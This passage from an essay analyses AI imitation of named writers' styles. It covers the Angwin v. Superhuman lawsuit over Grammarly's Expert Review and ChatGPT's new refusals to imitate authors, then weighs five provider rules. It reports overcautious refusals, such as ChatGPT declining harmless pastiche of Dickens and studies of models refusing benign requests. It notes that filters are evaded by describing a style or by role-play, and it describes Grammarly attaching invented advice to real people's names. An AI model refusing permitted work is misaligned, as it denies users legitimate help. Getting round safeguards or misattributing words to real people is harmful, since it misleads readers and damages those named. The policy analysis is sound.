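The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national right against unauthorized digital replicas and a procedure for getting them taken down. The first version failed to pass, and its sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025. It covers only replicas of a person's voice or visual likeness, so it would not apply to even a perfect imitation of someone's writing.

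### Angwin v. Superhuman

The best-known lawsuit over AI and writers' identities, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), concerns a Grammarly feature that gave writing advice under real people's names. Grammarly, a program that corrects and improves users' prose, added the feature, Expert Review, in August 2025 for customers paying $12 a month. According to the complaint by the journalist Julia Angwin, when a customer uploaded a draft, the program displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece". It might then display "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and a summary of her career. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared under her name beside particular passages. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by her, and a button inserted sample text into the draft. Other "experts" included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse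 Tyson and Julie Brill, a former FTC commissioner.

Angwin had never agreed to this. She found out on March 9, 2026, when the journalist Casey Newton wrote about discovering that the feature presented him as an expert too. Angwin's *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026) describes a friend's screenshots of the feature. For a draft news article about hospital websites that sent patients' private information to Facebook, the program suggested, under Angwin's name, opening with a patient called Laura, whom it had made up. An investigative reporter could lose her job for publishing that. Angwin called the product "a deepfake of my mind" in an essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*.

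Angwin alleges that Grammarly analyzed her published work to predict what advice she would give, then put her name on the prediction. As she describes it, the feature didn't write in her style. She claims it harmed her because customers would credit or blame her for judgments she never made, and because she lost control over the commercial use of her name.

Grammarly at first let writers opt out by email, according to Defector's *Vindicated At Last In My Years-Long Loathing Of Grammarly*, but there was no list of experts to check, so writers had to use the tool to see whether it suggested them. On March 11 Shishir Mehrotra, chief executive of Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, announced that the company was disabling the feature. He wrote that a new version would give experts "real control over how they want to be represented", in a post that Pixel Envy's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class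 Action Lawsuit Over Its A.I. ‘Expert Review’* reproduces.

Angwin sued the same day. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent, a group she puts at several hundred people or more. Two of her four claims are under California law, one based on its publicity statute and the other on earlier court decisions. The third is under New York's statute, and the fourth is that Superhuman unjustly enriched itself. She is asking for damages, the company's profits from the feature, and a court order to stop.

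Mehrotra apologized but is contesting the case. He told Times Higher Education (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, 2026) that the company had announced the withdrawal before the suit, that few people had used the feature, and that the legal claims were "without merit". Grammarly said the suggestions were only "inspired by" the experts' work. The philosopher John Kaag told the magazine that this was "garbage" and that Grammarly was using scholars' names to make its feedback more credible. Kaag has his own chatbot at a company called Rebind, built with his agreement from 30 hours of his recorded commentary.

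New York law seems to favor Angwin. As Schneider reads it, once a use counts as advertising or trade, the company is liable unless it has written consent, and the names were part of a paid service. Superhuman could argue that "inspired by Julia Angwin" is a truthful reference to her published work, as it might be in a textbook. But a textbook would describe advice that Angwin had given, and the "Laura" suggestion was not hers. The New York claim can't help every writer whose name appeared, because the section that Angwin relies on protects living people and the feature also offered advice from bell hooks, who died in 2021.

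The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl in Manhattan, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled on the claims. Angwin's strongest point is that Grammarly used her name. If it had credited the same advice to "an investigative journalist", she would have to persuade a court that readers recognized her anyway.

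## Should providers restrict writing in a named person's style?

Grammarly attached writers' names to advice without imitating their prose. ChatGPT did imitate named writers on request, but in July 2026 it began refusing some of these requests, although OpenAI had published no rule against them. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) describes an audit, published by the research outlet No Latency on July 15, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. The article reports that by July 27 ChatGPT was also refusing to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway.

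Preventing fraud was probably not why ChatGPT stopped imitating named authors. Authors are suing OpenAI over its use of their books, and when Engadget asked for a mystery in Agatha Christie's style, ChatGPT replied that her works were still under copyright. Copyright can't fully explain the restriction, though, because it also covers Dickens, who died in 1870. Fierro Rodríguez (2026), in *Ya no se puede jugar a imitar a autores con ChatGPT*, attributes the change to legal survival rather than conscience.

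Refusals like these could also serve as a defense against impersonation. The argument for using them that way has four premises:

1. Models make convincing imitation of a particular person cheap.
2. Imitation adds to fraud or manipulation.
3. If providers refused to imitate people, there would be less fraud or manipulation.
4. Refusing would cost legitimate users less than it saved everyone else.

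If all four hold, providers should refuse.

### Cheap imitation, mostly out of reach

Imitation is cheap. The best imitations in the chat experiments by Shi and colleagues cost less than $5 in computing, and Wellyanto and colleagues paid 3.9 cents per model call, without training anything.

Whether an inexpensive imitation is convincing depends on who is judging it. Wang and colleagues conclude that models still struggle to imitate the styles of everyday authors, and forensic software rejects most prompted imitations. But people usually don't run forensic software on their email. In Shi's study of chats, people who knew the person being imitated accepted the best imitation 44% of the time, which is often enough to make the attempt worthwhile for a fraudster.

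However, that imitation came from a small model that anyone can download, and the commercial models did much worse. So the evidence that imitation is convincing comes largely from a model whose developer can't refuse requests once someone has downloaded it.

The exception is fine-tuning that a provider sells as a service. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on novelists' complete works, and GPT-4o runs only on servers that OpenAI or its partners control. A provider that sells fine-tuning this way receives the whole archive before training starts, so it could ask whose writing it is. Asking at that point would interrupt far fewer people than a rule covering every chat.

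### Fraud that needs no imitation

Most recorded fraud succeeded without imitating anyone's writing style, and no trial has measured how much imitation adds. Style probably matters most in messages that claim to come from someone the recipient knows well, such as a daughter supposedly texting from a new phone.

The case for restriction is stronger for forged quotations, such as the imitated debate answers that the British public found more authentic than the real ones. The model needed only a name, a question and a paragraph from Wikipedia, so refusing requests to imitate a named person would have prevented these forgeries. It would also have blocked satirists, who need the same kind of prompt.

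### What a refusal would stop

A user may be able to get around a name filter by describing the author's style instead of typing the name, as Hajdari (2026) points out in *Copyright win*. An impostor who has the site manager's emails can also ask a model to imitate them without naming him.

Many of the models that Shi and colleagues tested refused direct requests to deceive someone for money, but all of them eventually did so while playing a real person.

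Restrictions still deter people with little skill, since a scammer who forgets to fill in the brackets in an email template is unlikely to train a model at home. But the scammers we know to be careless made no attempt to sound like the editor they were impersonating, so they would be hindered more by a model that refused to write the scam itself than by one that refused to imitate a style.

A provider can see a customer's whole account, while a model answering one request has only a few emails and an instruction. Suppose one customer pastes in messages from thirty managers at thirty companies in a week, and each time asks for a note about new bank details. No secretary would do that, and the provider can close the account without any rule about style, as OpenAI closed the accounts behind the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns.

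Watching for patterns would not have helped Jo, because her impostor needed only one mailbox and one email, too few to form a pattern. It also intrudes on honest customers' privacy, because the provider has to inspect the private mail they paste in.

### What a refusal would cost

The largest group of people who ask for a particular person's style may well be those asking for their own. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited a model's drafts to sound more like themselves. Michigan Public's *AI is contentious among authors* (2024) reports that some novelists have tried to train models on their own books. It also cites a poll by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, in which 13% of authors said they used AI at all. Someone whose illness makes typing slow or painful has more at stake, because a model with their old letters could turn a few words into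 a reply their friends would recognize. A ghostwriter working for a consenting client needs the same kind of imitation.

Teachers and critics ask for writing in other people's styles. A teacher might want the same weather report in the styles of Dickens and Hemingway to show a class the effect of sentence length. In 1908 and 1909, Marcel Proust retold a newspaper story about a swindler who claimed he could manufacture diamonds, in the styles of Balzac, Flaubert and others. The imitations were humorous literary criticism. Two of the writers he imitated, Émile Faguet and Henri de Régnier, were alive then.

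ChatGPT's new refusals block this kind of play. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* that the chatbot would not rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in Stephen King's style, though nobody could mistake the result for the work of either writer. But a request for John Steinbeck's style produced a 750-word story about the Depression that borrowed his themes, and a user who wants more can describe the style at length. So a single refusal may be only a small loss to the user.

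However, models trained to refuse harmful requests tend to refuse harmless ones too. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), researchers asked models from seven families to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and the models declined 75% of the time, even when the request involved nothing dangerous. Imitating someone's writing is a different kind of request, but the result suggests that a model trained to refuse fraudulent imitation would refuse many honest requests too.

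This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that imitation raises the share of recipients who pay from 11% to 14%, that each payment is $6,400, as Jo's was, and that half of the fraudsters a provider refuses find another way. Refusing one fraudulent request saves an average of 0.03 × 0.5 × $6,400, or $96. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, a provider that refuses all 10,000 turns away 9,999 honest people to save $96. The refusals prevent more loss than they cause only if each honest person loses less than a cent.

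The table gives the break-even cost under other assumptions. The last column uses about $123,000 per payment, the average loss in business email compromise complaints the FBI received in 2025.

| Fraudulent share of refused requests | Break-even cost per honest user, $6,400 payments | Break-even cost per honest user, $123,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.01 | $0.18 |
| 1 in 100 | $0.97 | $19 |
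| 1 in 20 | $5 | $97 |

Nobody has published the real shares, but a rule against imitating anyone would probably be near the top of the table, because nearly everyone it stops is honest. A rule that applies only when the message also asks for a payment, a password or a change of bank details could be near the bottom. This is a good reason for a model to be careful about money requests in someone else's name, but a much weaker reason to refuse to imitate a style.

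### When nobody loses any money

The argument from consent and dignity doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Hearing (2023) reports that in January 2023 a fan sent the musician Nick Cave lyrics that ChatGPT had written in his style. Nobody had deceived Cave or caused him any loss. He thanked the fan and admitted to liking one line, but he called the song "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human" in a letter that Exclaim! reprinted. Writing a song, he said, "requires my humanness". He was objecting to what the imitation leaves out, which gives people a reason to think less of the song but not obviously a reason to stop the fan from asking for one.

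The journalist Maureen Ryan had a different complaint when she found her name in Grammarly's Expert Review. In *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants* (2026), she writes that she spent years building her reputation and that the company took it: "You wanted to take things without permission, so you did." She was also angry that the company had used dead people's names and left the living to spend their own time getting out.

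Imitating someone without permission is worse when the imitation is bad. Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* describes advice that Grammarly's feature gave in the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, including a suggestion to open with "chalk dust in the air". A reader who believed Carreyrou thinks this way would have the wrong idea of him, even if the advice did no other harm.

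Grammarly's disclaimer, quoted by Language Log, said that the names did not indicate any endorsement, but this did not solve the problem. The philosopher John Kaag told Times Higher Education that using scholars this way still "implies endorsement or participation that was never agreed to". Labels inform readers about the text, but Ryan and Kaag were objecting on behalf of the people named.

All of these complaints except Cave's are about names, and they are harder to extend to style alone. *FAVoR* (2026), which adapts models to individual bloggers, argues that publishing a blog is not blanket consent to having a model imitate it. *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026) makes a legal case for protecting visual artists' styles. It argues that American copyright covers the arrangement of elements in a building, and that an image model learns the same kind of arrangement from an artist's pictures.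 The analogy falls short because copyright in a building protects only that building, and other architects can still work in the same style.

In *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, Bambauer and Woods (2026) think bills giving artists this sort of control are almost certain to fail, because American intellectual property law has long been hostile to moral rights, which let artists control attribution and how others alter their work. Providers could still adopt such a rule voluntarily.

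The best reason to treat models differently from Proust is that they make imitation quick and inexpensive. The law professor Robert Brauneis told Bloomberg Law that nobody could previously imitate an individual's style "as well and as inexpensively" as AI can. Writing a parody by hand takes talent and time, so most people are never parodied. If the site manager's colleagues can generate a farewell speech in his style in ten seconds, they can also generate his supposed opinion of every customer, and he may reasonably mind even if everyone knows it's a joke.

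A person whose writing is imitated may mind even more that someone pasted their emails into a chatbot. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used involved 2,949 other people, who had written about three-fifths of the messages and had not explicitly consented. Shi and colleagues left out messages from anyone who had not agreed. Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging services to notify the other person when someone connects a shared conversation to an AI system, and to let that person refuse. They also suggest a procedure for "identity infringement" claims, modeled on copyright takedown notices. This handles consent better than having the provider refuse requests, because the person affected makes the complaint and the provider doesn't have to guess what they would want. But it can't remove a clone that someone keeps on a private computer.

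Providers can't require consent for all imitation, because the people whom satirists and critics most need to imitate would refuse. Even when the person named consents, readers may have concerns of their own. The Authors Guild tells writers who claim authorship that "the words should be your own". *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* raises a similar concern, that removing the signs of AI writing makes it harder for readers to know whom they are dealing with. Readers accept ghostwriting in a politician's memoir, but they might not in a letter of condolence.

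### Five rules

One option is **no restriction**. Of the published rules, xAI's as of January 2025 came closest to this. In practice, No Latency found that Google's Gemini imitated living authors without any caveat. Supporters can argue that fraud is already a crime, that a text doesn't reveal what its user will do with it, and that anyone with a downloaded model can ignore the other four rules.

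OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban deceptive use in their written policies. In the audit, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot imitated living authors but added caveats about originality. A ban on deceptive use targets the harmful act and would have allowed Proust's pastiches. However, models can seldom detect in advance that a text will be used to deceive.

No major provider appears to have adopted a written rule against imitating private individuals specifically. Perplexity refused to imitate Amazon reviewers, but in the audit it also refused to imitate living authors, so its rule may be broader. The case for such a rule is that satire and criticism rarely require imitating a private person, such as a site manager. Private people are also less able to respond to a forged statement, because they may not even hear about it, while a president can deny one on television.

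Providers could refuse to imitate any living named person who hasn't consented. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026), which presents a method for imitating authors, recommends "restricting imitation of living authors without consent". ChatGPT has refused to imitate dead authors as well as living ones. The Authors Guild advises its members not to use AI to mimic other writers' distinctive styles. Julia Angwin, who is suing over the Grammarly feature, wants a federal right of publicity because some state laws cover only advertising or only celebrities (essay excerpted by FlowingData, 2026). Her proposal concerns commercial use of identity more than private requests to a chatbot. The principle behind a consent rule is that people shouldn't have to prove harm before someone asks their permission.

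Providers could allow writing in a named person's style if the output is labeled or the person's consent is verified. *FAVoR* calls for author consent, disclosure to the people affected and controls on access. Wellyanto and colleagues would generally require both disclosure and consent. Kaag's own chatbot meets the standard because the company contracted for his commentary, credits it to him and uses his words verbatim. The rule is appealing because honest users can comply with it and most impostors can't.

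Here is what each rule does with the same five requests, assuming that the provider spots people by name.

| Request | No restriction | Deceptive use banned | Private individuals refused | Living named people refused | Label or verified consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sonnet after Shakespeare | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with a label |
| A satirical column as the sitting president | Allowed | Allowed if readers can tell | Allowed | Refused | Allowed with a label |
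| An email as the user's boss, from pasted samples | Allowed | Banned if it deceives, but the model can't tell | Banned, but missed if nobody gives the name | Banned, but missed if nobody gives the name | Needs the boss's confirmation |
| A message as the user's late mother | Allowed | Allowed if the reader knows | Refused if the rule covers the dead | Allowed | Allowed with a label |
| A new email in the style of the user's own | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless users type their own name | Allowed unless users type their own name | Allowed once users prove who they are |

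The name filter gives the wrong result in the two most important cases. It blocks the column about the president, which almost nobody would believe he wrote, and allows the email from the boss, which resembles the email to Jo.

A provider could fix the second mistake by treating pasted samples, or the signatures on them, as if the user had named the person. But a model can't tell a user's own emails from a boss's, because in both cases it receives a few messages signed by one person and a request for another message. The boss, the boss's secretary and an impostor could all send the same request. Unless the provider knows who is asking, it has to either help or refuse all three.

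Verified consent is supposed to supply that knowledge. The easiest way for a user to prove consent would be to connect the named person's mailbox, since only its owner should be able to do that. But Jo's impostor was sending from the site manager's mailbox, so this check would have certified the impostor as the site manager. A confirmation sent to the manager's phone would have worked, unless the impostor had that too. The provider would then be making the check that Jo should have made by phone. Wellyanto and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents that write as their owners. The agent could handle trivial messages alone, but a person would have to approve any financial commitment.

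Labels have the opposite weakness. They will stay on satire, where the joke depends on them, but an impostor will delete the label before sending the email.

In these cases, the ban on deceptive use works better than any rule about style, provided that models are cautious about writing requests for money in another person's name and someone watches for patterns across accounts. Consent rules make more sense where a company sells a named person's identity, as Grammarly did, or trains a model on an archive that belongs to someone other than the customer. There, the provider knows whose identity or writing it is using and has time to ask for consent.

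The message from the late mother is the hardest to write a rule for. She can't consent, unless she left instructions, and a label adds nothing if the only reader is the child who asked for the message. Wellyanto and colleagues count such digital legacies among the good uses of the technology. But if the child sends the message to a grieving father from the mother's old number, without telling him, it is impersonation. The text could be the same in both cases, and the provider would have no way to know how it would be used.
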